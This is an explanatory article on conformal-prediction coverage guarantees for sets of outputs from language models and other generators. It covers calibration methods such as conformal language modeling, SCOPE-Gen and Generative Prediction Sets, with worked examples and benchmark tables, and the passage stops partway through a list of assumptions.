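# Coverage guarantees for sets of candidates from generative models: what they promise and what they need from the generator

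## What does a coverage guarantee for a set of generated candidates promise?

A coverage guarantee for a generative model is a promise that, with at least a stated probability, a set of its outputs contains at least one that is good enough for the task. The methods come from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns any predictive model's rough confidence into sets of answers with a known error rate. Researchers have recently adapted it to language models and other generators, because users can ask these systems for several answers and keep one that works.

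Suppose a programmer describes a function to a coding assistant, and the assistant returns five programs. The programmer needs one that gives the right output on every test in a suite. The language model that writes the programs is the generator, and each program is a candidate. The tests are the acceptance rule, a function that takes a prompt and a candidate and returns 1 if the candidate is good enough and 0 if it is not. Coverage is the probability that the returned set contains at least one acceptable candidate. The error level, written α or ε, is the largest probability of a miss that the programmer will tolerate. At α = 0.1, at least nine sets in ten should contain a passing program. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, using MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises,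 and DS-1000, a collection of data-science tasks.

The guarantee applies to the set as a whole. Four of the five programs may be broken, and the guarantee doesn't identify which one works. It also depends on the acceptance rule. If the rule is to pass three weak tests, a program that passes them counts as a success even if it crashes on the next input.

Acceptance rules vary between tasks. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) accepted an answer to a trivia question only if it exactly matched a reference answer. For machine-written chest X-ray reports, they required agreement with a radiologist's report on 14 diagnostic labels. They also proved that a guarantee calibrated with a stricter rule still holds for the true standard, provided that every candidate the stricter rule accepts is truly acceptable. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a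 general framework for conformal guarantees on generated outputs, requires only the verdicts on past cases, so human evaluators can supply them in place of an automatic rule.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the usual way to get a coverage guarantee when the possible answers form a short list. Suppose a software team has a classifier that reads a bug report and gives each of 40 modules a probability of being at fault. The team wants a set of modules that contains the right one with probability at least 1−α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure as follows.

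1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when answer y fits input x badly. Here the score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to module y.
2. Collect a calibration set: n bug reports whose faulty module the team knows, and which played no part in training the classifier. Compute the score of the correct module for each.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
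4. For a new bug report, return every module whose score is at most q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, step 3 gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.83, the team returns every module that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.17. The set may contain one module for a clear report and four for a vague one.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if shuffling it in any way leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, such as an archive of old bug reports, although those draws are not independent.

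The new report's score for its unknown correct module and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores in total. If the reports are exchangeable, so are these scores, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties between scores can only raise this probability. Without ties, coverage equals ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) for any n, so it exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1).

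This argument holds even if the classifier is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of a score that is pure noise, where the procedure returns a random set of labels that is large enough to reach the target coverage but useless. The score must still be fixed before the calibration data come in. For instance, Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a user who keeps whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration set loses the guarantee, even with exchangeable data.

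A small calibration set can make the target impossible to meet. With n = 8 and α = 0.1, step 3 requires the score at position ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. Using the largest would give a coverage of 8/9, or 88.9%, just short of the 90% target. The convention is to set the threshold to infinity and return every possible answer. The smallest calibration set that avoids this has 9 cases at α = 0.1, 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01. Returning all 40 modules is valid but gives the team no information. Returning every possible program is impossible, so when the calibration set is too small, a method that generates programs has to abstain, which means returning an explicit "no guarantee" instead of a set.

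### Why text, code and molecules need something else

Step 4 requires checking every possible answer, which is impossible for programs, free text and molecular structures. A regression problem also has infinitely many possible answers, but they lie on a line, so the procedure can return an interval around the prediction without checking each number. Programs have no such order, because changing one character can make a program behave quite differently, while programs with very different code can do the same job.

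Step 2 is also a problem because it requires the score of *the* correct answer. As Shahrokhi and colleagues note, a request for a sorting function has many correct answers. The generator may produce several that are as good as the reference solution without ever producing the reference solution itself.

The user of a generator can also do little except draw samples from it. Any set the user returns must come from, say, 25 draws, which may include no acceptable answer. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) describes the problem this causes for calibration. The usual score measures how far the model's output is from an acceptable answer, so it is undefined for a calibration prompt with no acceptable sample.

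The adapted methods therefore change the event whose probability they guarantee from "the set contains the correct answer" to "the set contains something that the acceptance rule accepts". They also use calibration to set the rules by which the user draws and keeps samples, as in conformal language modeling (Quach and colleagues), instead of using it to filter a list of all answers.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain that the guarantee still requires exchangeability, but only between whole cases, each consisting of a prompt and the full sequence of answers drawn for it. The answers within a sequence need not be exchangeable, so a user can instruct the generator to make its third program different from the first two, provided the same instruction applies to every prompt.

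### Two forms of the promise

Write D for the calibration set, X for the new prompt, C(X) for the set returned for it, and A(X, y) for the verdict of the acceptance rule on candidate y. The marginal guarantee is

P( some y in C(X) has A(X, y) = 1 ) ≥ 1 − α.

Everything inside the brackets is random: the calibration prompts, the new prompt, the generator's samples, and any chance element in the acceptance rule, such as which of several experts wrote the reference answer. The 90% is an average over all of these, so it applies across many hypothetical teams that each collect their own calibration set and then receive one new prompt.

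The other form has two levels, with ε as the error level and a second tolerance δ:

P( P( some y in C(X) has A(X, y) = 1 | D ) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is taken over new prompts and the samples drawn for them, with the calibration set fixed, so it is the coverage one team will see in the long run. The outer probability is taken over the draw of the calibration set. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 in 100 calibration sets give a long-run coverage of 90% or more, and the rest may give less.

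The second form is more useful to a company that calibrates its coding assistant once and then serves thousands of prompts, because its coverage depends on the one calibration set it drew. How much the two forms differ depends on n, the number of calibration cases. For independent data without ties, the long-run coverage of split conformal prediction varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution, which is defined on the numbers between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, its parameters are 90 and 10, which gives a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets then give less than 90% coverage, even though the marginal guarantee holds. At n = 1,000, Angelopoulos and Bates report, coverage typically lies between 0.88 and 0.92.

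The same distribution allows a conversion from one promise to the other. A user who wants the two-level form can run the marginal procedure at a stricter α. Shahrokhi and colleagues did this in order to compare their marginal method with a two-level one, and the price falls as the calibration set grows. Their figures for ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 are these:

| Benchmark | Task | Calibration prompts | Marginal α required |
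|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | short Python programs | 113 | 0.0526 |
| DS-1000 | data-science code | 200 | 0.0594 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 330 | 0.0662 |
| MATH | harder mathematics problems | 1,250 | 0.0814 |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | 4,486 | 0.0900 |

On MBPP, the stricter level means taking the 108th smallest of the 113 scores, whereas the marginal procedure at α = 0.1 would take the 103rd. The stricter level makes the sets noticeably larger for a team with few labelled prompts, but only very slightly larger for one with thousands.

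The two-level guarantee also requires a stronger assumption about the data. Exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues assume independent draws from one distribution for the two-level one. The empirical distribution of the calibration scores must approach the true distribution as n grows, and exchangeability alone does not ensure this.

Neither form guarantees coverage for an individual prompt. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with a population in which 90% of cases belong to one group and 10% to another. Sets that always cover in the larger group and never in the smaller one satisfy a 90% guarantee. So it would be wrong to tell the programmer that the set on the screen has a 90% chance of containing a working program, because the 90% applies to the stream of prompts from which this one came.

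Neither formula implies that a method can deliver a useful set at every α. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) takes marginal coverage as the ideal target and identifies an upper bound on the coverage of any set built only from sampled answers. Validity holds for every generator because a method may abstain, but whether the method can reach a chosen error level without abstaining depends on the generator.

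### The difference from pass@k

People who evaluate code generators already report a number that resembles coverage, called pass@k, which is the share of benchmark problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. If each independent draw solves problem x with probability p(x), the chance that k draws include a success is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k, and pass@k averages this chance over the benchmark. Pass@k can be high. Shahrokhi and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, an older and small OpenAI model, produced a correct answer within 25 samples on about 85% of MATH problems.

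That 85% is a measurement, and it comes with no promise about the next prompt. Part of the reason is sampling error. A pass@5 of 0.90 on 99 problems is compatible with a true rate of 0.85, and nothing in the calculation corrects for that. The conformal threshold does include a correction, in the n+1 and the rounding up, and this is why it can refuse to give an answer when n = 8. (A pass rate computed from eight problems looks just as definite as one computed from eight thousand.)

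With pass@k, the evaluator fixes the number of samples and measures the success rate, whereas the user of a coverage guarantee fixes the error level first. Calibration then determines how many samples to draw and which to keep, possibly more for some prompts than for others.

Unrepresentative benchmarks are a problem for conformal methods as well as for pass@k. If the programmer's prompts differ systematically from the calibration prompts, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Unlike pass@k, though, the guarantee comes with an explicit condition under which it holds for new prompts, and a user can ask whether that condition is plausible.

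### Distribution-free and model-based guarantees

Both formulas above are distribution-free, meaning that they require exchangeable or independent data but no correct description of how prompts, answers or errors arise. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the result holds however badly the underlying model fits the data. They also stress that it holds at every sample size, whereas much of classical statistics offers only an approximation that improves as n grows.

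A model-based guarantee, by contrast, holds only to the extent that a model's probabilities match the real ones. For example, if the bug classifier's probabilities were exactly right, the team could skip calibration, list the modules from most to least likely, and stop once their probabilities added up to 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this procedure and note that it fails to provide coverage in practice because the probabilities are imperfect.

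Quach and colleagues give a toy version for sampled candidates. Suppose each draw succeeds independently with a known probability p. All k draws fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so to keep the chance of a miss at or below ε, the user needs the smallest whole number k that is at least log ε / log(1 − p). With p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, that is seven draws, which miss about 8% of the time. But if the true p is 0.1, seven draws miss 48% of the time, and the procedure has no step that would detect this. Quach and colleagues call the assumption of a known p unrealistic and calibrate on judged cases instead.

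Model-based reasoning is still useful. Shahrokhi and colleagues use the same formula with an estimated p to guess the number of draws, then correct the guess by conformal calibration. An error in the estimate then leads to extra samples or more abstention, but the coverage guarantee still holds. A purely model-based guarantee lacks this correction, but it needs no judged calibration cases, which in some applications nobody can supply.

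### Origins

Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of conformal prediction in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders described another in 1999. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory at length in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace this history and also find related ideas in the statistics of the 1940s, including Samuel Wilks's tolerance regions, which are ranges built to contain a stated share of a population.

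This work mostly assumed one correct answer per input. In 2021 Adam Fisch, Tal Schuster, Tommi Jaakkola and Regina Barzilay relaxed this assumption with "expanded admission", under which a set succeeds if it contains any of several admissible answers. Early applications to language were limited to tasks where the options could be listed, such as classification and multiple-choice questions.

In 2023, the same four researchers, working with Victor Quach and others, applied the acceptance rule to free text in *Conformal Language Modeling* and stated the guarantee in its two-level form. Shahrokhi and colleagues returned to the marginal form in 2025 with a simpler calibration. In 2026, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues presented a single framework that includes several existing methods as special cases. They also extended it to outputs other than text, including a guarantee that an image generator's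 output does not reproduce a memorised training image.

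## How is a set of samples calibrated to earn the guarantee?

A user who can only draw samples from a generator has to decide, for each prompt, which candidates to discard and when to stop drawing. In conformal language modeling, Quach and colleagues express these decisions as three thresholds. They find values that meet the chosen error level by using calibration cases in which candidates have been judged acceptable or not. Later methods take less work to set up because they calibrate the thresholds one at a time or calibrate only the number of draws.

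### Drawing, discarding and stopping

For each prompt, conformal language modeling repeats the following steps until it stops or reaches the sampling budget K.

1. Draw a candidate from the generator.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below a threshold λ₂.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any candidate already in the set is above a threshold λ₁.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set.
5. Stop if the confidence score of the whole set has reached a threshold λ₃.

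If the budget runs out first, the user gets whatever the set contains at that point.

Suppose the coding assistant runs with a quality threshold of 0.10, a similarity limit of 0.85 and a stopping threshold of 0.90, and the confidence score of a set is the sum of its members' quality scores. One prompt might then go like this:

| Draw | Quality | Highest similarity to a kept program | What happens | Set score |
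|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | none kept yet | kept | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.05 | not needed | discarded for low quality | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.97 | discarded as a near-duplicate | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | kept | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.55 | kept, and drawing stops | 0.93 |

The programmer receives three programs from five draws.

Quach and colleagues used the language model's own probability for a text, adjusted for length, as the quality score. For similarity they used ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. They tried several set scores: the number of draws so far, the highest quality score in the set, and the sum of the quality scores.

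As in split conformal prediction, the user must fix the scores before calibration, but the scores need not be accurate. If the language model gives high probabilities to wrong answers, the set score may reach λ₃ before the set contains a correct answer on many prompts. Those prompts count as misses during calibration, which pushes λ₃ up, so bad scores lead to larger sets and more draws.

### From a count of misses to a certificate

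A setting is one choice of values for the three thresholds. To test a setting, the user runs the procedure on every calibration prompt and applies the acceptance rule to the resulting sets. The loss for a prompt is 1 if its set contains no acceptable candidate and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the observed miss rate.

A low observed miss rate may be luck. Suppose a team has 200 calibration prompts and wants a true miss rate of at most ε = 0.2, with at most a δ = 0.05 chance of being wrong. One setting misses on 32 prompts, or 16%. But a setting with a true miss rate of 20% would miss on 32 or fewer of 200 prompts about 9% of the time. That exceeds the 5% limit, so the team can't certify the setting.

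The 9% is a p-value: the probability of a result at least this good if the true miss rate were exactly ε. For m misses among n prompts it is the lower tail of a binomial distribution,

p = P( Binomial(n, ε) ≤ m ) = Σ C(n, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to m,

and the setting passes if p is no larger than δ. These are the exact values for n = 200 and ε = 0.2:

| Misses | Observed miss rate | p-value | Certified at δ = 0.05? |
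|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14% | 0.018 | yes |
| 30 | 15% | 0.043 | yes |
| 31 | 15.5% | 0.063 | no |
| 32 | 16% | 0.090 | no |

With 200 prompts, the team needs an observed rate of 15% or less to certify that the true rate is at most 20%. This margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 prompts, an observed rate of 16% would give a p-value below 0.001.

Quach and colleagues prove that this p-value is valid. The calibration prompts are independent, so the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with an unknown miss probability. If that probability is above ε, low counts are rarer than they would be at ε, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. The proof uses no approximation, so it also holds for small calibration sets.

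Small calibration sets limit which settings can pass the test. Even a setting with no misses in n calibration cases has a p-value of (1 − ε)^n, so at ε = 0.1 it takes at least 29 cases to get below 0.05. The marginal form of the guarantee needs only 9 cases at the same error level.

### Testing many settings at once

With ten possible values for each threshold, there are 1,000 settings, and testing each one at the 5% level would not be enough to earn the guarantee. If every setting had a true miss rate just above 20%, up to about 50 would be expected to pass by luck, and the user would then pick the passing setting with the smallest sets.

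Quach and colleagues handle this with Learn Then Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced in 2021. This framework treats calibration as a multiple-testing problem. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its true miss rate is above ε, and rejecting that hypothesis certifies the setting. The testing procedure must keep the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of certifying even one bad setting, at or below δ.

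The simplest such procedure divides δ by the number of tests. For 1,000 settings, the limit becomes 0.00005. With 200 prompts, a setting could then have at most 19 misses, compared with 30 for a single test, so few useful settings would pass.

Fixed sequence testing is less wasteful. The user orders the settings before looking at the test data, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. Suppose the fourth setting is the first whose true miss rate is too high. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if the fourth one passes, and the chance of that is at most δ, here 5%, no matter how many bad settings come later.

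The order matters a great deal because a single chance failure near the front of the queue ends the testing. Quach and colleagues build the queue with Pareto Testing, a method that Bracha Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues published in 2023. They use part of the calibration data to estimate each setting's miss rate and inefficiency. They drop any setting that another one beats on both measures, and they queue the rest from most to least likely to pass. They then run the tests on the remaining calibration data.

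The guarantee holds for all the certified settings at once, so the user may choose any of them, even by using the same calibration data again. Quach and colleagues choose the setting that minimizes a combination of the average set size and the share of excess draws, weighted equally. If the procedure draws ten candidates and the fourth is the first acceptable one, six of the ten draws are excess.

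If no setting passes, the procedure returns a null result, and the user has to abstain on every prompt. The calibration set may be too small, or the generator may produce too few acceptable candidates within the budget for any setting to reach ε. The user can't tell which from the null result alone.

The outcome is the two-level form of the guarantee.

### The first experiments

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using generators that were small by 2023 standards. GPT-2 connected to an image encoder wrote chest X-ray reports, T5-XL summarised news articles, and LLaMA-13B answered questions from TriviaQA. A news summary counted as acceptable if its ROUGE-L overlap with a human-written summary was at least 0.35. The X-ray task used the label-matching rule mentioned earlier, and the trivia task used the exact-match rule.

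The experiments used a budget of K = 20 and δ = 0.05, with 100 trials per task. In each trial, 10% of the judged cases were used to build the queue, 20% to test it and 70% to measure the result. The tests therefore had about 1,500 prompts for the news task and about 3,000 for the other two, many more than most teams with human judges could collect.

The average miss rate over the trials often matched the target and never exceeded it. This supports the theory, but it is a weaker test than checking the guarantee directly, which is that at least 95% of individual calibration sets give a miss rate at or below ε. For the scores based on the model's own probabilities, the average was close to the target, so with calibration sets of this size the correction for luck made the procedure only slightly more cautious than necessary.

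The baseline for set size, "first k", draws the same number of candidates for every prompt, discards none, and calibrates only k. On TriviaQA, the highest-score and summed-score versions produced sets less than half as large, averaged over the error levels that were both reachable and non-trivial. The gain was much smaller on the longer texts, where first k produced sets of competitive size at every reachable error level, though stopping on the highest quality score still wasted far fewer draws. Set size probably fell more on TriviaQA because trivia answers repeat. When a generator gives the same name five times, it adds only one candidate to the set, and the repetition is a sign of confidence. Two X-ray reports seldom have the same wording.

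The similarity threshold can discard many samples even when the quality threshold discards none. At a very lenient error level of ε = 0.7, the calibrated quality threshold was minus infinity, so it discarded no summaries. For a news article about boat wreckage off the coast of Oregon, the procedure drew 19 summaries and discarded 11 as near-duplicates. Only the 19th met the acceptance rule.

A user who receives eight summaries doesn't know which one is good, so Quach and colleagues added a threshold for marking individual sentences as reliable. They calibrated it with the same p-values and tests, using a loss of 1 if any marked sentence is wrong. To keep this separate from the calibration of the set, they tested the sentence threshold on all 20 draws, which contain at least as many wrong sentences as the smaller set a user sees. Both guarantees hold at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ.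 In the X-ray and news tasks, marking sentences with a separate classifier captured more of the content of the human reference texts than marking them with the generator's probabilities.

### Calibrating in stages to save expert checks

This kind of calibration requires judging whether each candidate is acceptable. Different settings discard different candidates, so one setting may keep the first acceptable candidate while another discards it. If it is discarded, the set counts as a miss unless a later acceptable candidate is kept. With K = 20 and 600 calibration prompts, this can require 12,000 judgments. A program can easily make that many, but a radiologist would need weeks.

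Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, reduce this cost by separating the three decisions. Their method, SCOPE-Gen, first draws an initial sample and then prunes it with two filters in succession:

- The generation stage adds fresh draws until a running score passes a threshold. The score can be the number of draws, or it can also take account of their quality.
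- The diversity filter starts from one candidate chosen at random. It then repeatedly adds the candidate least similar to those it has already kept, and stops when the next one would be too similar.
- The quality filter takes the candidates from best to worst and stops when quality falls below a threshold.

A filter can remove candidates but never add any. The final set therefore contains an acceptable candidate exactly when the initial sample had one and neither filter threw out the last of them. This makes coverage a product:

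The probability that the final set contains an acceptable candidate is the product of three probabilities: that the initial sample contains one, that the diversity filter keeps one if it received one, and that the quality filter keeps one if it received one.

Each factor depends on its own threshold, given the stages before it, so the user can calibrate the stages in order. The targets for the stages only have to multiply to the overall target. At α = 0.3, the default configuration of Kladny and colleagues allows the initial sample to contain no acceptable candidate 24.8% of the time and each filter to remove the last acceptable candidate 3.5% of the time, since 0.752 × 0.965 × 0.965 = 0.70. The generation stage gets most of the allowed error because the generator's failures are the hardest to reduce.

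Split conformal prediction is enough to calibrate each stage. Candidates enter the set in a fixed order and the running score only rises, so each calibration prompt's score is the running score when its first acceptable candidate enters. The threshold is the usual conformal quantile of these scores. Each of the three stages needs its own portion of the calibration data, and a filter's threshold is based only on prompts whose incoming set contains an acceptable candidate.

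The first acceptable candidate for a prompt fixes the score, so the judge doesn't need to assess the later ones. If the first three of twenty X-ray reports are wrong and the fourth is right, the radiologist reads only four.

Kladny and colleagues compared conformal language modeling with SCOPE-Gen, using 600 calibration prompts at α = 0.3 and repeating each experiment 300 times. They used the three tasks from the earlier work and added one in which a generator had to restore a missing atom to a drug-like molecule. Each cell below gives the number for conformal language modeling first, then the number for SCOPE-Gen.

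| Task | Verdicts per calibration prompt | Average set size | Failed calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.6 / 2.9 | 2.0 / 1.2 | 0% / 0% |
| X-ray reports | 20.0 / 4.2 | 14.4 / 7.4 | 24.0% / 20.3% |
| News summaries | 20.0 / 3.5 | 6.7 / 3.7 | 2.3% / 5.7% |
| Molecules | 19.3 / 8.6 | 17.4 / 9.4 | 9.7% / 9.7% |

For X-ray reports, SCOPE-Gen needed about a fifth as many verdicts as conformal language modeling. One calibration took 0.07 seconds of computing, compared with 114 seconds for conformal language modeling's search over settings. Limiting conformal language modeling to ten draws per prompt halved the verdicts it needed, but 82% of its calibrations on X-ray reports then ended in a null result, as did all of those on molecules.

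The comparison of set sizes is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because SCOPE-Gen gives the marginal guarantee and conformal language modeling gives the two-level one. To compare them, Kladny and colleagues used the fact that a two-level guarantee with tolerances ε and δ implies a marginal error of at most ε + δ − εδ. This bound covers the worst case, in which an unlucky calibration set gives no coverage at all, but the coverage would usually be just short of the target. Conformal language modeling therefore had to meet a stricter standard than necessary, which made its sets larger.

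Set size also depends on the choice of score. The table uses the summed score. With the highest-quality score, conformal language modeling returned 2.3 molecules on average and SCOPE-Gen returned 9.7. Filtering doesn't always produce smaller sets either. On X-ray reports at α = 0.35, the initial sample without filtering had 4.0 members on average, compared with 4.3 after both filters. Each filter uses up part of the error allowance and part of the calibration data, so the initial sample has to be larger to compensate.

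The reduction in verdicts doesn't depend on any of this, because it comes from the order of the checks. However, Kladny and colleagues used only automatic acceptance rules and left trials with human experts for later work.

### Calibrating the number of draws

Shahrokhi and colleagues use a simpler method, Generative Prediction Sets, which removes only identical outputs and calibrates only the number of draws. For each calibration prompt, they record how many draws the generator takes to produce its first acceptable candidate. A set of k draws contains an acceptable candidate exactly when this count is k or less. Covering an endless space of programs therefore reduces to finding an upper limit for a whole number, which conformal prediction can already do.

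In the plainest version, the limit is the same for every prompt. Suppose a team has 19 calibration prompts and a budget of 25 draws, and finds these first-success counts, sorted from smallest to largest:

1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 26.

None of the 25 programs drawn for the last prompt was acceptable, so its true count is above 25 and the team records it as 26. At α = 0.1, ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest count, which is 14. The team then draws 14 programs for every new prompt. By the usual rank argument, a new prompt's count is 14 or less with probability at least 90%.

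If two of the 19 prompts had failed, the 18th smallest count would have been 26. This exceeds the budget, so the team would have had to abstain on every prompt.

A single limit also wastes draws, because six of the 19 prompts needed only one. Shahrokhi and colleagues therefore train a predictor to estimate p, the chance that one draw succeeds, from the prompt. The formula for independent draws then gives a first estimate of the number needed, log α / log(1 − p), rounded up. At α = 0.1, that is 4 draws for a prompt with p = 0.5 and 22 for a prompt with p = 0.1.

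The guess may be too low, so calibration adds a correction. Each calibration prompt's score is the number of draws by which its first-success count exceeds the guess, or zero if it doesn't. The correction is the usual ranked value of these scores, and it is added to the guess for every new prompt. If the correction is 3, the prompts above get 7 and 25 draws. A harder prompt with p = 0.08 would need 28 + 3 = 31 draws, which is over the budget, so the method abstains on that prompt only.

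A good predictor also prevents hopeless prompts from raising the correction for the others. For example, a calibration prompt that failed 25 times has a count of 26. If the predictor gave it p = 0.05, the guess was 45 draws and the score is zero. If the predictor wrongly gave it p = 0.5, the guess was 4 draws and the score is 22. Enough scores of that size raise the correction to 22, which puts nearly every new prompt over the budget. The coverage guarantee holds with either predictor, but with the second, the user gets sets for very few prompts.

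Shahrokhi and colleagues tested two predictors on answers from GPT-4o-mini: a linear model that used only the probability of the prompt's wording, and a neural network that used the internal activations of a language model processing the prompt. OpenAI doesn't give access to GPT-4o-mini's activations, so they took them from Phi-2, a much smaller open model. They compared both predictors with conformal language modeling at δ = 0.05, running their own method at the stricter marginal levels that match the two-level guarantee.

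The table gives the abstention rates on MATH. For conformal language modeling, it shows the range over four versions that differ in the set score and in whether they discard candidates.

| Error level ε | Activation-based predictor | Linear predictor | Conformal language modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 7% | 97% | 90–92% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 0% | 1% |
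| 0.30 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini fails to solve about 15% of these problems within 25 draws, so at ε = 0.10 any valid method must abstain on some of them. Conformal language modeling can only abstain on all prompts or on none. Its 90–92% abstention rate at ε = 0.20 means that at least 90 of the 100 trials ended in a null result and the rest produced sets for every problem. The activation-based predictor abstains on individual problems, so it can still answer the easier ones. The linear predictor uses the same calibration but has almost no advantage over conformal language modeling, so the activation-based predictor's gain comes from the quality of its predictions.

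An abstention counts as a success in the coverage guarantee. At ε = 0.10, the activation-based version's reported coverage was 93%, including the 29% of problems on which it abstained. So it returned a set with a correct answer for about 64% of all problems, or roughly 90% of those it answered, though the guarantee doesn't apply to the 90% figure.

When all the methods return sets, the differences between them are modest. At ε = 0.25, the activation-based version drew about 11 answers per problem, while conformal language modeling drew between 15 and 24 to return sets of 14 or 15. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems at ε = 0.20, the activation-based version abstained on 4% of problems and conformal language modeling on 82–91%. On MBPP, where its predictor had only 150 training examples, the activation-based version abstained more often than conformal language modeling, and at ε = 0.15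 it abstained on every prompt.

Training the predictor thus requires many more judged answers. On MATH, Shahrokhi and colleagues used 2,500 problems, each with several judged answers, in addition to the calibration problems. Judging that many answers is easy for mathematics and code but hard for X-ray reports, where SCOPE-Gen is the more natural choice. Fixing the number of draws in advance lets a user request them all in one batch and decide whether the prompt is worth attempting before generating any answers. But because the method doesn't evaluate the candidates, it can't stop early when the second draw is plainly good, or leave out the poor ones.

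### Outputs other than growing sets

SCOPE-Gen and Generative Prediction Sets rely on the fact that adding candidates to a set can't reduce its coverage. Conformal language modeling doesn't need this condition, because Learn Then Test tests each setting separately. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows where the condition is needed. It extends conformal prediction from coverage to the average of any non-negative measure of success, such as the share of a patient's findings that a report mentions.

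Let λ be a parameter that makes the output more cautious as it increases, and let U(λ) be the success on a case at that setting. For a target average γ, the user chooses the smallest λ at which the successes on the n calibration cases total at least (n + 1)γ. With n = 99 and γ = 0.9, the total must be at least 90. For coverage, where each success is 0 or 1, this is the same as taking the 90th smallest score.

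The proof compares this position with an imaginary one.

1. Suppose the user also knew the result of the new case, and chose the smallest λ at which the average over all n + 1 cases reaches γ. Call this position λ*.
2. This choice treats the n + 1 cases alike. By exchangeability, the expected success on the new case at λ* equals the expected average, which is at least γ.
3. The position that the user really chose is at least as high as λ*. The n calibration cases alone already reach the required total there, and the new case can only add to it.
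4. If success never falls as λ rises, the expected success on the new case at the real position is therefore also at least γ.

Conformal risk control requires that success never falls in any individual case as the setting being calibrated is raised. A set that only gains members as the setting rises meets this condition automatically, but many other outputs don't. Suppose the output is a single image, and the aim is to avoid reproducing an image from the training data. Raising the setting makes the generator work from a more heavily altered prompt. Across many prompts, more alteration means fewer copied images. For one particular prompt, though, the second alteration may give a new image and the third may bring back a memorised one, and a single reversal like this is enough to break the condition.

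Conf-Gen relaxes this requirement. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues observe that step 4 needs only the expected success on the new case, given the positions that calibration selects, not to fall as λ rises. Success in individual cases may rise and fall. They prove that the same choice of λ then still gives an expected success of at least γ.

This framework extends conformal risk control to more kinds of output, such as a single image or an ordered sequence, and success can be a grade instead of a yes or no. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues apply it to conversational systems that must ask enough clarifying questions before they answer, and to AI agents whose sequence of attempts must include a correct solution. They also use it to choose a subset of the trees in a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, so that enough of the chosen trees give the right answer.

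The weaker condition is harder to check. A growing set clearly keeps its members, but whether heavier alteration lowers the average rate of copying depends on the generator and the prompts. A user can look for increases in the average rate over the calibration cases as alteration gets heavier, but a finite sample can't rule them out.

Conf-Gen also requires the output to meet the target on every case when the parameter being calibrated is at its highest setting. A generator that sometimes produces nothing acceptable can't satisfy this with its own candidates. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues therefore add "abstain" as a possible output and count it as a success.

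## How good must the generator be for a chosen error level to be reachable?

If abstention counts as a success, a coverage guarantee holds for any generator, however bad. Suppose the programmer's coding assistant produced only random characters. None of its output would pass the tests, so every calibration prompt would be a miss, no threshold would qualify, and the method would abstain on every new prompt. The method would never return a set that misses, so the guarantee would hold at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.001.

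A guarantee is valid if the method returns a set with no acceptable candidate at most as often as promised. Validity comes from exchangeability and the calibration calculation. An error level is reachable, for a given generator and sampling budget, if a method can meet it without abstaining. This depends on how often the generator produces candidates that pass the acceptance rule.

Quach and colleagues make this distinction when they list the assumptions behind conformal language modeling. They assume that prompts are independent draws from one distribution, that the user can sample from the model, and that the acceptance rule is a good proxy for quality. They then name two qualities of the model that they don't assume:

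- An acceptable answer exists, and the model can express it.
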